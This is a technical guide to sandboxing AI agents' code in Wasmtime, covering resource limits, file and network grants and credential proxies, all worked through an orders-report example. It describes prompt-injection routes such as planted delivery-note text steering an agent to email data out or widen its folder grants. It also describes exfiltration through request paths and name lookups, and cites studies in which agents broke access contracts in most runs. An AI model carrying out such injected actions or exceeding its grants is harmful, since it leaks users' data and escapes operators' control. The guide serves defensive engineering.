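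Counting every instruction equally would also leave a loophole, since a single `memory.copy` can move millions of bytes. Wasmtime's *VariableOperatorCost* therefore lists 16 kinds of operation, including copying, filling and growing memory, that the host can meter by the byte, page or element. The Bytecode Alliance's *Stream*, a public feed about work on Wasmtime, describes the behaviour as slightly odd, since some operations are metered by the byte in one case and by the element in another. The count is still always the same for a given module.

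Fuel counts are comparable only between runs made under the same conditions. Crabbox, a software project that plans to meter Go programs by fuel, lists conditions that include the same module, Wasmtime version, cost settings, files, clock readings and random values. Even then, the remaining fuel count may be slightly wrong after a trap, because Wasmtime gives up some precision there for speed. Wasmtime advises hosts that need exact counts not to reuse a store after a trap.

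### Stopping by the clock

Epoch interruption is the timer-driven method, in which the host increments a counter, called the epoch, at regular intervals. Each store has a deadline, and the compiled code compares the epoch with it at the start of every function and every loop iteration. This adds less overhead than fuel because the guest only reads a number that rarely changes instead of keeping its own count.

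Suppose the host increases the epoch every 10 ms and sets a guest's deadline 100 ticks ahead to stop it after one second. The guest can start at any moment between two ticks, so the hundredth tick comes between 990 and 1,000 ms after it starts. A host that wants to guarantee the full second needs 101 ticks. At a billion instructions a second, the 10 ms variation amounts to 10 million instructions, or more than 800,000 rounds of the 12-instruction loop. A busy machine makes the stopping point even less predictable. A program that needs almost exactly a second may therefore finish on one run and trap on the next with the same inputs.

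Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* puts the slowdown from epochs at around 10%, and *config.rs* gives 14.4% on one benchmark. *config.rs* also reports that, in some measurements, programs ran up to two or three times faster with epochs than with fuel. Wasmtime's developers are working on a third method, which interrupts the guest by making a page of memory inaccessible. It slowed the same benchmark by only 2.8%, but it is unfinished, and where it stops the guest also depends on timing.

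For the orders job, fuel is the better choice. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends it when runs must be reproducible, and the slowdown won't be noticeable on a few thousand rows. Epochs make more sense for a service that runs heavy computations and never needs to reproduce the exact point where a run stopped.

A guest can also overrun its epoch deadline during a large copy, because `memory.copy` checks the deadline only once, before it starts. A cap on memory keeps the overrun small. On a machine that copies 10 GB a second, a guest with 128 MiB of memory could overrun by about 13 ms. Wasmtime's extreme example, a 128 GiB copy in a 64-bit memory, would take nearly 14 seconds at the same speed.

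### Time spent in the host's functions

Fuel and epochs limit only the guest's own code. If the guest calls a host function that waits for a web server that never responds, the guest executes no instructions and uses no fuel. The epoch keeps rising, but the guest code that would compare it with the deadline isn't running. Work inside host functions also uses no fuel, so a call that copies a 100 MB reply may use only a few units.

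The host therefore needs an ordinary timer for the whole run, and it must regain control from the guest to enforce the limit. With the asynchronous versions of the WASI functions, Wasmtime suspends a waiting guest and returns control to the host's event loop, which can cancel the wait when time is up. A guest that is busy computing must also pause periodically so that the event loop can check the timer. Wasmtime's *Struct Config* recommends combining a timeout on the whole run with regular epoch-based pauses. Fuel can also trigger such pauses.

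agent-sandbox has a timer with a serious gap. It runs the guest on a separate thread with synchronous functions, and when the time is up it returns a timeout error to its caller. But Tokio, the Rust library that manages the thread, can't cancel this kind of task once it has started. The guest carries on until it finishes, runs out of fuel or gets stuck in a web request, and it can still write to its working folder. In the orders job, this would mean that report.json could change after the harness had already told the model that the program failed.

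The library also reports running out of fuel as a timeout, but auditors need to tell the two apart. A program that ran out of fuel will do so again with the same budget and inputs, whereas one that ran out of time might finish on a faster machine.

If each guest runs in a separate process, the parent program can enforce a time limit by killing that process. This works whether the guest is computing or waiting inside a host function. LLM WASM Sandbox's documentation gives an example with a limit of 30 seconds.

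### Memory, stack and output

A 32-bit memory can't grow beyond 4 GiB, but Wasmtime sets no lower cap by default. According to Wasmtime's *limits.rs*, a size cap applies to each memory separately, and a store may hold 10,000 memories. With a cap of 128 MiB, a store could therefore use about 1.2 TiB in theory. The host should also limit the number of memories, since an interpreter normally needs only one.

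Function tables have no default size cap either, and each entry takes 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. agent-sandbox caps its memory but not its tables. The risk is small when the operator chose the module, because a script can't grow a table unless the interpreter provides a way. The risk is larger if the host accepts modules that the agent compiled.

When a guest tries to grow its memory past the cap, `memory.grow` returns −1. CPython can usually turn this into a `MemoryError`, which the model can read and respond to, perhaps by processing a file in smaller pieces. This failure happens at the same point on every run, but the operating system can also refuse memory when the machine is short of it, and that varies between runs. *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests allocating the maximum size in advance so that any such refusal happens before the program starts.

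The cap covers only what the guest allocates. It excludes Wasmtime's own records, web replies that a host function keeps, and output that the host has captured.

The stack limit is 512 KiB by default, and a guest that exceeds it traps. Python normally raises its own `RecursionError` first, though a program can increase Python's recursion limit. Increasing Wasmtime's limit is risky because it does not give the thread more stack. If the host allows 2 MiB on a thread with only 512 KiB left, deep recursion can abort the host process, including every other guest in it. Asynchronous runs get a separate stack of 2 MiB, which leaves 1.5 MiB for host functions at the default setting. Wasmtime can reuse these stacks for other guests without clearing them. This is safe unless the compiler has a bug, but a host that serves several customers can have Wasmtime clear them before reuse.

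Output needs a limit because a program can print without end, and the host usually keeps the text in its own memory until the run is over. agent-sandbox allows 1 MiB for normal output and another 1 MiB for errors. That is a lot for an agent, since 1 MiB is about 260,000 tokens (the units in which language models process text) at about four characters per token. LLM WASM Sandbox's sample settings allow 100,000 bytes, or about 25,000 tokens. If the harness cuts the output, it should add a note saying so, because the model might otherwise treat half a table as the whole table. agent-sandbox also gives the guest an empty input, so a program can't hang waiting for somebody to type.

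Printed text can also contain control sequences that make some terminals write files or execute commands, according to Wasmtime's *Security*. Wasmtime makes these sequences harmless when the guest's output goes straight to a terminal. A harness captures the output instead, so it has to filter the log before anyone views it in a terminal.

### Settings for the orders job

These settings are a reasonable starting point for each of the agent's programs if the host runs every program in a new store and a separate process.

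| Limit | Wasmtime's default | Orders job | When the guest reaches it | Same point every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Off | 1 billion units | It traps | Yes, with the same module, Wasmtime version, settings and inputs |
| Epoch deadline | Off | Off | It traps | No |
| Memory | 4 GiB for each 32-bit memory | 128 MiB, one memory | Growth fails, usually with a Python error | Yes, unless the operating system refuses memory first |
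| Table entries | No cap | The interpreter's starting number | Growth fails | Yes, with the same exception |
| Guest stack | 512 KiB | 512 KiB, or more if the interpreter needs it | It traps | Not reliably, since Wasmtime calls the limit approximate |
| Output | Depends on how the host collects it | 100,000 bytes each for normal output and errors | The host cuts the text or stops the guest | Yes, if the host counts bytes |
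| Time for the whole run | No limit | 10 seconds | The host kills the process | No |

The fuel should run out well before the timer does, so that an endless loop always ends in a stop that an auditor can reproduce. If the guest uses a billion units a second, the budget lasts about one second, and the timer would stop the program first only if it ran more than ten times slower. The timer is then mostly for calls that hang in the host. The harness should record which limit ended each run, because a rerun may not reproduce a stop by the timer.

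Each of these limits applies to a single program. An agent that gets an out-of-fuel error can write another program and receive another billion units of fuel, so the harness also needs a limit for the whole job, such as 20 programs or 10 billion units.

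## Granting access to files

A guest that stays within its fuel and memory limits can still damage or leak any file the host lets it use. For the orders job, the host has to decide which folders to grant, whether the guest may write to them, and how long each grant lasts.

### How one file gets opened

Suppose the host has opened a folder and named it `/data` for the guest, and the agent's Python program runs `open("/data/orders.csv")`. *Preopens*, a documentation page for one WebAssembly runtime, explains how the C library inside the module converts this absolute path to a relative one before calling the host. When the guest starts, the library gets the name of each preopened directory from the host and records which descriptor number, from 3 upwards, goes with each name. To open the file, it then calls `path_open` with the number 3 and the relative path `orders.csv`.

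Wasmtime looks up number 3 in its table and finds an open directory and its permissions. If the directory is read-only and the guest tries to create, empty or write to a file, Wasmtime returns an error without calling the operating system. Otherwise it resolves the path, opens the file and adds a new entry to the table. The new entry has the same permissions as the directory, so a guest can't gain write access by first opening a subdirectory.

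The directory handle alone would not confine the guest to that directory. Linux also lets a program look up a path from a directory handle, as the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* explains, but the handle only sets the starting point. The path can still leave the directory through "..", which means the parent directory, or through a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another path.

WASI's notes on path resolution describe how a host can keep a path from leading outside the granted directory. The host splits the path at the slashes and opens one part at a time, telling the operating system not to follow links. If a part is a link, the host reads the path stored in the link and puts that path's parts ahead of the ones it still has to open. For "..", the host goes back one step in its own list of the folders it has passed through. If that list is empty, the path would leave the granted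 directory, so the host refuses it.

| Path the host receives with the handle for `/data` | Result |
|---|---|
| `orders.csv` | Opens |
| `old/../orders.csv` | Opens, if `old` is an ordinary folder |
| `../data/orders.csv` | Refused, although it leads back to the same file |
| `/etc/passwd` | Refused, because it is absolute |
| `latest.csv`, a link to `orders.csv` | Opens |
| `latest.csv`, a link to `../archive/orders.csv` | Refused |
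| `latest.csv`, a link to `/data/orders.csv` | Refused, because the link's text is absolute |

The host refuses the third path because opening it would reveal to the guest that the parent folder contains a folder called `data`. The last row can surprise people, as in a Wasmtime (2023) discussion where a user had granted the entire host filesystem and still got an error for an absolute link. A developer suggested that the rule against absolute links was the cause and proposed a relative link instead.

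Deleting `old/..` from the text of the path before opening anything can go wrong if the system has symbolic links. If `old` is a link to a folder elsewhere, `old/..` means that folder's parent, not `/data`. *Dot Dot Considered Harmful* describes a library in Google's Fuchsia operating system that simplifies paths this way, which works because Fuchsia had no symbolic links at the time.

Opening the path one part at a time also protects against changes during the lookup. If the host checked the whole path before opening it, another program could replace a folder with a link after the check. Recent Linux kernels can do the whole lookup in one system call, `openat2`, with an option that keeps it beneath the starting directory.

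These rules protect the host only if the runtime follows them. *Implement proper path resolution* (ncruces, 2024), an issue opened for the Go runtime wazero, reports that wazero's WASI filesystem did not properly sandbox file operations. The project documented this prominently, but an operator who assumed all WASI runtimes behave alike could have missed it.

### Capsicum

Capsicum, presented in 2010 and included in FreeBSD since version 9.0, applied the same idea to ordinary programs before WASI existed. A program starts with its user's normal rights, opens what it needs and then enters capability mode. From then on it can use only the descriptors it holds and any that another program passes to it. Flags can limit a descriptor to certain operations, such as reading. CloudABI later built a complete programming interface around this model, and WASI based its path rules on CloudABI's.

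A Capsicum program has to give up its rights, so it can enter capability mode still holding a file that it opened by mistake, while a WASI guest starts with no rights. However, the FreeBSD kernel enforces Capsicum's limits, whereas a WASI guest's limits depend on a runtime that normally keeps all its user's rights. An operator on FreeBSD could in principle combine the two systems by running the runtime itself in capability mode.

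### Refusing or replacing an interface

In the Component Model, file access is a separate import, so the host can decide whether to allow it before choosing which directories to share. A program that only converts currencies can omit this import, and then it cannot open files through WASI even if the host's directory settings are wrong.

Withholding the filesystem interface from a component that imports it is safe, but an interpreter that needs a filesystem won't start. The host can instead supply the interface with an empty list of directories. The interpreter then starts if it doesn't need to load anything from a folder, and the agent's program gets an ordinary error when it tries to open a file.

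The host can also give the guest a substitute filesystem, since WASI lists replacing one implementation of an interface with another among the main features of version 0.2. The most useful substitute is an in-memory filesystem. The host loads the contents of orders.csv into it, the guest reads and writes as usual, and the host takes report.json out at the end. No folder on the host's disk backs this filesystem, so an error in path resolution can't give the guest access to the host's files. *Preopens* documents a runtime that applies the same idea to WASI 0.1, with some directories that exist only in memory and others that have a name but refuse every request.

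In-memory files need their own size limit because the cap on linear memory doesn't cover what the host stores. Pydantic gives each folder in Monty a memory budget, which covers changed files and the temporary results of file operations.

An interpreter's import list can't show whether a particular program needs files. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's program itself. The model writes its code in Scala, and the compiler checks it against the surrounding program before running it. Access to a file or network connection is a value in the program, and with an optional compiler check switched on, the code can use only the values available at that point. If any line fails to compile, none of the code runs, and the model gets the compiler's errors and tries again.

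On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated programs. That figure includes ordinary type errors, so it is a poor measure of how often models try to do things they aren't permitted to do. The method relies on the Scala compiler and runtime being correct, and it does not cover agents that write Python.

### Settings for the orders job

The host creates two folders for the job. It copies orders.csv and the file of exchange rates into one and leaves the other empty. With Wasmtime's Rust library, it then makes two grants:

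```
wasi.preopened_dir("/jobs/1042/in",  "/data", FsPerms::ReadOnly)?;
wasi.preopened_dir("/jobs/1042/out", "/out",  FsPerms::ReadWrite)?;
```

According to Wasmtime's documentation, the first argument is the real folder and the second is its name inside the guest. The two can differ, so the host doesn't have to expose its disk layout to the guest. The job's data needs no other grant. If the CPython build keeps its standard library in a folder instead of inside the module, the host must also grant that folder, read-only.

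Wasmtime's *FsPerms* defines the two settings. `ReadOnly` lets the guest read every file and folder under the directory, along with details such as sizes and dates. `ReadWrite` also lets it create, change and delete files and folders. There is no write-only setting, so a guest can read whatever is already in its output folder, which is one reason to start with an empty folder.

The folder names that the guest program sees should not overlap. *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence* reports a test in which the host granted one folder as `/` and another as `/lib`. Opening `/lib/marker.txt` directly gave the file in the second folder, but opening `/` first and then `lib/marker.txt` within it gave a different file, stored in the first folder. Separate names such as `/data` and `/out` avoid this problem.

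Neither setting limits disk space. A report of a few kilobytes needs little space, so the host could put `/out` on a 10 MB volume. A program that writes without end would then get an error when the volume is full.

### Copying files in or mounting them

The host can grant access to the folder where the company keeps its orders, or it can copy the needed files into a new folder and grant access to that. Copying is better for the orders job because the new folder contains only the files that the host chose, and nobody else changes them during the run. The copy also preserves the exact input that an auditor will need later. If each of the 4,000 rows takes 100 bytes, the file is about 400 KB, so copying it takes almost no time.

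Copying also limits the damage if the runtime fails to enforce a read-only grant. OSV, a public vulnerability database, published two such flaws in 2026. OSV's *Wasmtime* (2026) describes the first, published in June with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which let a guest modify files it had permission only to read. The second, published in July, let a guest overwrite files the host had exposed as read-only. A guest that exploited either flaw against a copy would have spoiled one job, but with a mounted folder it could have changed the company's real orders.

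Mounting makes more sense than copying for large data. Copying 50 GB at 1 GB a second takes 50 seconds, and most programs will read only part of it. If its storage system supports snapshots, the host could take one and mount it read-only. The host could also use an overlay, which reads from the original folder but stores every change separately, so the host can inspect the changes before accepting or discarding them.

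### One sandbox per program or per session

If each program runs in a new sandbox, it starts with a clean memory and loses its access to files when it stops. A sandbox that lasts for the whole session keeps variables and open files between programs, which saves work if the data is slow to load. But it also keeps anything a planted instruction caused an earlier program to leave behind, and its grants tend to accumulate as the agent asks for more.

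Sandbox start-up time is negligible, so the orders job can use a new sandbox for each program. Each program should also get a new `/out`. Otherwise the fourth program might find an incomplete `report.json` left by the third and treat it as finished. If one program must pass results to the next, the host can check a named file and then move it into the next program's `/data`. This leaves a clear record of what passed between them.

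Files must never pass from one user's session to another's this way, even if both users work for the same company.

### Withdrawing a grant

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title to mean access that an agent keeps after the reason for it has ended. The paper tests PORTICO, a program that checks every tool call a coding agent makes and withdraws temporary access when a subtask ends. PORTICO doesn't use WebAssembly, but a WebAssembly host could manage access to directories in the same way.

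Someone writes a contract for each task before it begins. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what it may never do. In the paper's example, an agent must add a timeout setting to one source file and then to a second, `serialization.py`. At first it can use only the first file, its test file and the test command. When it requests `serialization.py`, PORTICO checks the contract before issuing handles, each valid only for one file, certain operations and this grant.

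Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the tools the model sees and rejects any later call that uses one. The file's name may still be in the model's conversation, but the model can't open the file with the name alone. PORTICO ends a grant only in response to a trusted event, such as the result of a test it launched itself. The model can't end or extend the grant by writing that the subtask is complete.

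To test withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs without breaking the contract. When the agent then tried to use the temporary access again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six more cases, a live model received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter version-control data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them all. These results show that the mechanism works, but the other version was almost certain to allow reuse because it never withdraws access. Santos-Grueiro also says that such cases don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

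A broader test ran agents five times in each of 17 scenarios where forbidden files or actions were easy to access. Agents with full access broke the contract in every run. Agents broke it in 82% of runs with a fixed list of permitted tools, in 86% with an ordinary sandbox, and in none of the 85 runs with PORTICO. The comparison favours PORTICO because the same contract set its rules and defined what counted as a violation.

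Agents finished fewer tasks under tighter control. On 37 coding tasks, again with five runs each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 each for the fixed list and the sandbox. When agents could not request more access at all, success fell to 21%, so a host that starts with narrow grants needs a way to extend them. The case for withdrawing access was weaker in tests on real Python projects. In the main comparison of 14 tasks, with one run each, every set-up finished every task without a forbidden action. In supplementary runs, PORTICO completed 31 of 42, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some grants had ended too early, and the model sometimes didn't ask for access again.

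Under WASI 0.1, as the WASI Subgroup notes, a running module can't request access to another directory, so the host has to grant it when starting the next program. Withdrawing access is simple if each program has its own sandbox, because the access ends when the sandbox does.

Withdrawing access to a folder during a long session needs more care. Renaming the folder doesn't work, because the open descriptor refers to the folder itself, not its name. If the folder is removed from the runtime's table, the guest can still use any file it has already opened, since each open file has its own entry. Ending the sandbox is the safest way to withdraw all access.

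For the orders job, the host should keep offering `/data` to new programs until it has checked report.json itself, for example by confirming that the file is valid JSON with one total per country. A message from the model that the job is finished is not enough reason to close the grant, because the model may still have to correct the report.

### When the tool call states the grant

Monperrus's wasm-agent, a prototype coding agent, has no shell. The model writes Rust, calls one tool to compile it to WebAssembly and calls another to run it in Wasmtime. The second tool takes a list of folders to grant. For example, `wasi_agent_run::/work` lets the program use the real folder `wasi_agent_run` under the name `/work`. The log of tool calls therefore shows which folders each program could reach, unlike a log of shell commands, where one short command may start other programs and change files anywhere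 the user can.

The model chooses the folders, though, so a planted instruction could make it grant access to a much wider folder. The log would record this but not prevent it. A supervising program needs to reject every folder outside the task's workspace before the run starts, which is easy because the folders are listed in a separate field.

The log also overstates what each program needed to change. wasm-agent runs Wasmtime's command-line tool, and *Fix wasmtime-wasi path_open(TRUNCATE...)* (pchickey, 2026) says that this tool gives write access to every folder it grants. So a program that only needed to read its folder could have changed any file in it, and the log doesn't show whether it did. An auditor can find out by comparing the files before and after the run, as part of a full record.

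### Common failures and how they show

The most common mistake is probably granting access to a directory that contains more than the job needs, since WASI grants access to whole directories and the needed file is often stored with others. The mistake rarely shows in normal use because the job works just as well. The operator can find it by running a short program in the sandbox that lists every file it can reach. For the orders job, the list should contain orders.csv, the exchange rates and perhaps the Python library. If it contains any other file, the grant is too wide.

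A writable folder becomes dangerous if the host later runs or trusts something in it. *CLI option for read-only directory* (Willison, writing as simonw, 2024) gives an example from running Python in Wasmtime. Willison had granted access to a folder that contained the interpreter's own WebAssembly file, so a Python program could overwrite the interpreter that the host would use next. In his case this would break the installation, but a malicious program could install an altered interpreter. Start-up scripts, build files and version-control hooks (scripts that run automatically on events such as a commit) carry the same risk. The operator can detect such changes by storing a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every file that the host will execute and checking it before each use.

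The host should be just as careful with report.json. WASI lets a guest create a symbolic link to any relative path, because the runtime checks links only when the guest tries to follow them. An ordinary program on the host has no such check and may follow the link to a file outside the folder. The host should therefore accept only a regular file with the expected name and a reasonable size, and open it without following links.

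Secrets can enter the sandbox along with the data. A project folder may contain a file of passwords or an access token in its version-control settings, and a customer may have typed a card number into a delivery note. The guest has permission to read all of this, so no error appears. The first sign may be a password in the program's output, after the harness has already passed it to the model. Copying in only a short list of named files keeps out stray password files, but operators still need to scan orders.csv for secrets or remove the columns that the job doesn't use. They can also plant a fake password in the source folder and search every output for it. If the fake password appears, real secrets could leak the same way.

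If files carry over between users, a job may start with files already in its output folder, or one customer's rows may appear in another's report. Wasmtime clears a guest's memory after use where it can, but the guest's files stay on disk until the host deletes them. Obelisk's *Preopended directory suppport* describes a workflow system that keeps disk access off until the operator enables it and has a setting for cleaning up the folder. A host without such a feature can create a new folder for each job, refuse to start the job if `/out` contains anything, and delete the input and output folders once it has saved the report and the inputs that an auditor will need.

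## Granting access to the network, tools and credentials

File grants determine what a program can read, and network grants determine where it can send that data. A careless network grant can therefore expose data even when folder access is carefully restricted. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists control of outgoing connections first among three measures it describes as mandatory for coding agents. Without this control, an attacker can use a planted instruction to get data out, even if the sandbox has no flaws.

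The orders job needs the network only to get each currency's euro rate. The host can supply these rates in four ways, from the narrowest grant to the widest.

| Grant | What the guest decides | What the host can check | Where the orders could end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | Nothing to check | Nowhere, unless another tool carries them out |
| One host function, `get_rate` | A currency and a date | Both arguments and the reply | A few bytes at the exchange-rate service |
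| HTTP import with rules | Whatever the rules leave open | The whole request and reply | The exchange-rate service |
| Raw socket with an allowlist | Every byte it sends | The address, the port and the amount of data | Any site that answers at the allowed address |

### No network

A WebAssembly host can deny network access by leaving out the HTTP and socket interfaces or, as with files, by supplying harmless substitutes. For the network, these substitutes return an error on every call.

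The host has to refuse name lookups too. A lookup turns a name such as `rates.example` into a numerical address by asking other servers, so the name leaves the machine and can carry data out. In Vercel's service for running agents' code in microVMs, the strictest network setting blocks lookups along with everything else, according to *Sandbox firewall*.

Lovell cites a rule of thumb from Meta that, until somebody solves prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of three things: use sensitive data, read untrusted content, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The orders job does the first two as soon as it opens orders.csv, which contains both the company's sales and text typed by customers. By this rule, its programs should stay off the network, which is a second reason to give them the rates in a file.

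This keeps the guest off the network, but the agent may still have access. The model reads whatever the program prints, and if it also has a tool for sending email, it can email the orders out.

A prepared file works here because the host can guess which rates the job needs. If the job had to convert each order at the rate for the day of the order, with ten years of orders and 150 possible currencies, the host would have to fetch about 550,000 rates to be sure of including the few thousand needed. A function that fetches one rate at a time would suit that job better.

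### One function that makes one kind of request

Suppose the company sells in eight currencies besides the euro. The host could offer the guest `get_rate(currency, date)`, written here in Python:

```python
CURRENCIES = {"CHF", "CZK", "DKK", "GBP", "NOK", "PLN", "SEK", "USD"}

def get_rate(job, currency, date):
    if currency not in CURRENCIES:
        return error("unknown currency")
    if date not in job.dates:           # the job's date and the seven days before it
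        return error("date out of range")
    if (currency, date) in job.rates:   # fetched earlier in this job
        return job.rates[currency, date]
    if job.calls >= 20:
        return error("call limit reached")
    job.calls += 1
    reply = fetch(f"https://rates.example/v1/{date}/{currency}",
                  timeout=2, max_bytes=4096, redirects=False)
    rate = parse_rate(reply)            # a positive number, or None
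    if rate is None:
        return error("no usable rate")
    job.rates[currency, date] = rate
    return rate
```

The guest passes only the currency and the date. The host adds `job`, its own record of the whole task, so the agent can't reset the call limit by writing another program. Only calls sent to the service count towards the limit. `fetch` is a helper on the host that makes a single web request and returns nothing if the request fails or the reply is too long.

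The host compares both arguments with short lists of exact values, so it never has to decide whether an unusual string is safe. It copies only three bytes from the guest's memory for the currency and ten for the date.

The 4,096-byte cap on the reply protects the host's own memory, which the guest's memory limit doesn't cover. Five requests in a row that hit the two-second timeout would use up the ten seconds the host allows for the whole run, so it may be better to give up after the second failure.

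`get_rate` returns a number and discards the rest of the reply. If an attacker took over the service and filled its replies with instructions for language models, those instructions would never reach the model, but a false rate still could. The host can catch large falsifications by rejecting any rate that differs from the previous day's by more than, say, 10%.

With a general HTTP client, a hostile program could send all 400 KB of orders.csv to any server in a single request. With `get_rate`, it can choose among only 8 × 8 = 64 different requests, so each one can convey at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Twenty requests can convey 120 bits, or 15 bytes, plus a little through their timing. That is enough for a short password but not a customer list, and only someone who can see the requests arriving at the exchange-rate service would receive it. Allowing more argument values would weaken this protection.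 With 150 currencies and ten years of dates, each request could convey about 19 bits.

A general client would also let the program try to reach servers inside the company's network, send requests that change or delete things, and return any text it found to the model.

The operator has to compile a small extension into the CPython interpreter to install the function, because CPython's WASI build can't call a custom import on its own. Willison did much the same for MicroPython.

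### An HTTP import with rules

A fixed function is too rigid for an agent that has to explore an unfamiliar web service. The host can instead supply the HTTP interface from WASI 0.2 and attach rules to it. The guest specifies each request, including the method, server, path, headers and body, and the host applies the rules to determine whether to send it.

The host is well placed to judge requests because it sets up the encrypted connection itself and can read the whole request. A firewall around a microVM has access to less. Vercel's firewall normally reads only the server name, which is sent unencrypted at the start of the connection. To check a path or header, it has to decrypt the traffic, which requires adding its own certificate to the sandbox's trusted certificates. Vercel also warns that when several sites share the same servers, checking the name alone doesn't guarantee which site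 answers.

For the orders job, the rule would allow `GET` requests, which are meant for reading, to `https://rates.example/v1/` and refuse everything else. Such a rule is easy to get slightly wrong because the same pattern can mean different things in different products. `*.example.com` covers `v2.api.example.com` in Vercel's firewall but not in Docker's product for sandboxing agents, where the asterisk stands for only one part of a name.

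Products also differ in how they handle a request that no rule covers. In the sandbox service described by Cloudflare (2026), setting a list of allowed hosts blocks all other hosts. Vercel likewise blocks domains that aren't on the allowed list, but its conditions on path and method only select requests for special treatment, such as adding a key. A request to an allowed domain that meets none of these conditions goes through unchanged. To block such requests, an operator has to add a final rule that answers every remaining request with an error.

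The host should check each redirect as a new request, since a permitted server can otherwise redirect the client to one that isn't permitted. It should also look up the server's name itself and refuse addresses inside the company's network.

Even a correct rule that restricts the guest to `GET` requests can let data out, because the guest can put data into the address it requests. If the service accepts addresses of 8,000 characters and the rule allows any ending to the path, the guest could send the whole orders file in about 50 requests, or somewhat more after encoding. The data would go only to the exchange-rate service, but the company never meant to share its orders with that service.

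### Raw sockets

A socket lets the guest send any bytes over a connection. The host can check the address and port before the connection opens and count the bytes afterwards, but it can't read them if the guest encrypts its traffic.

An allowlist for sockets uses numerical addresses, which are poorly suited to modern web services because one address may serve thousands of unrelated sites and a large service changes its addresses often. Vercel's firewall accepts both names and address ranges, but a rule about names doesn't narrow a rule about addresses, so allowing a wide range allows every server in it. If an operator allows only address ranges, the firewall also leaves name lookups unrestricted, even if every range is private. A WebAssembly host can avoid this by doing the lookups itself and giving the guest only the resulting address.

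Hosts usually grant a socket so that the guest can reach a database that doesn't use HTTP. Vercel can filter connections to Postgres databases by server name, but it can't add a password to them, so the password has to be inside the sandbox. It is usually better to grant a host function that runs one prepared query, such as `orders_for(month)`, because the host keeps the password and the guest can't write its own queries.

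### Credentials that the guest never holds

The exchange-rate service probably requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. If the host puts the key in an environment variable, any program in the sandbox can read it. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a stolen key can remain useful long after the sandbox has stopped.

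Alternatively, the host can add the key to requests as they leave the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, does this. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` in place of the key and sends its request with that. A program on the host, called a proxy, intercepts the request and checks whether it is for a service with a stored key. If so, the proxy overwrites the authorization header with the real key, forwards the request and returns the reply.

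A WebAssembly host can add the key in the function that sends the request, so it doesn't need a separate proxy. In `get_rate`, this takes only one more argument to `fetch`.

Keeping a key out of the guest stops the guest from copying it, but not from using it. Docker Sandboxes can also give a guest access to the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs data with private keys. Programs in the sandbox can't read the keys, but they can request signatures, which may be all an attacker wants. The proxy therefore has to check whether each request is an acceptable use of the key.

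| What the proxy checks | Orders job | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Which job sent the request, and whether its grant still applies | Job 1042, until the host has accepted the report | Another job uses the key |
| The destination, against those approved for this key | `https://rates.example` | The key goes to a stranger's server |
| The method and path | `GET`, with a permitted date and currency | The guest changes the account's settings |
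| Authorization headers from the guest | Removed before the key goes in | The guest sends data to somebody else's account at the same service |
| Redirects | Refused | The key follows a redirect to an unapproved server |
| The reply | Only the rate goes back | A reply that contains a secret delivers it to the guest |
| The amount of use | 20 requests | The guest runs up a bill |

The check on replies is easy to forget, but some services return a new token after a login, and that token also works as a key. Docker's proxy normally hides such tokens, but one setting passes them into the sandbox. Docker also has an experimental feature that replaces a placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request, including the body. Writing the key only into a header is safer, since a service may store or return text from the body.

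The proxy should log when it adds a key and which key it adds. If it logs only that it permitted a connection, an auditor can't tell whether it also sent a key.

Someone also has to approve each combination of key and destination. NVIDIA says that approving an action once and then allowing it many times is inadequate for actions that go beyond the sandbox's normal limits. But people who have to approve every request soon stop reading them. For routine requests, an approval that names the exact key and destination seems a workable compromise, as long as changing either one requires a new approval. Docker's design follows this idea for third-party agent set-ups. If nobody is there to answer the prompt, the sandbox starts without the key, which is the right default.

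The operator can also limit the key itself. A key that only allows reading exchange rates, with a monthly spending limit, does little harm even if every check in the table fails.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more power than its caller and misuses that power on the caller's behalf. Every host function can become one, because it runs outside the sandbox with the host's rights.

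Suppose the host had offered `fetch_page(address)` instead of `get_rate` for looking up exchange rates. The host machine is inside the company's network, so it can open the internal payroll site. The guest can't connect to that site itself, but it can pass the address to `fetch_page`, and the host will return the page. The guest stays inside its own memory, and nothing traps.

One remedy is to prevent the caller from choosing the dangerous part of a request, as `get_rate` does by always using the same server. Another is to require the caller to pass its own permission with the request. For example, a host function that saves a report should take the guest's descriptor for `/out`, a capability the guest already holds, instead of a path that the host would open with its own rights.

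Tools that the model calls directly are harder to protect, because the model picks their arguments after reading text that an attacker may have written. Suppose the agent has a tool `email_report(recipient)`, and an attacker plants a delivery note containing an outside address. The sandboxed program prints the note, and the model calls the tool with that address. Both actions are permitted, but the report's order data still goes to a stranger.

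*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where a value that should only serve as evidence ends up choosing or triggering an action. For example, a test log may show which file failed, but it shouldn't be able to mark a change as approved. The paper's system, CXI, checks each argument of a tool call separately. Text that an attacker could have influenced may go into a comment, but it may supply a file path only after trusted code has checked the path and released it for that one argument, and it can never fill in the approval field. CXI also checks what the call as a whole would do, then issues a permission that works once and only for that call.

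In 400 test runs on coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no call that bypassed these checks, and 231 runs completed their task safely. The protection depends on a correct policy and on the host accurately tracking what influenced each value.

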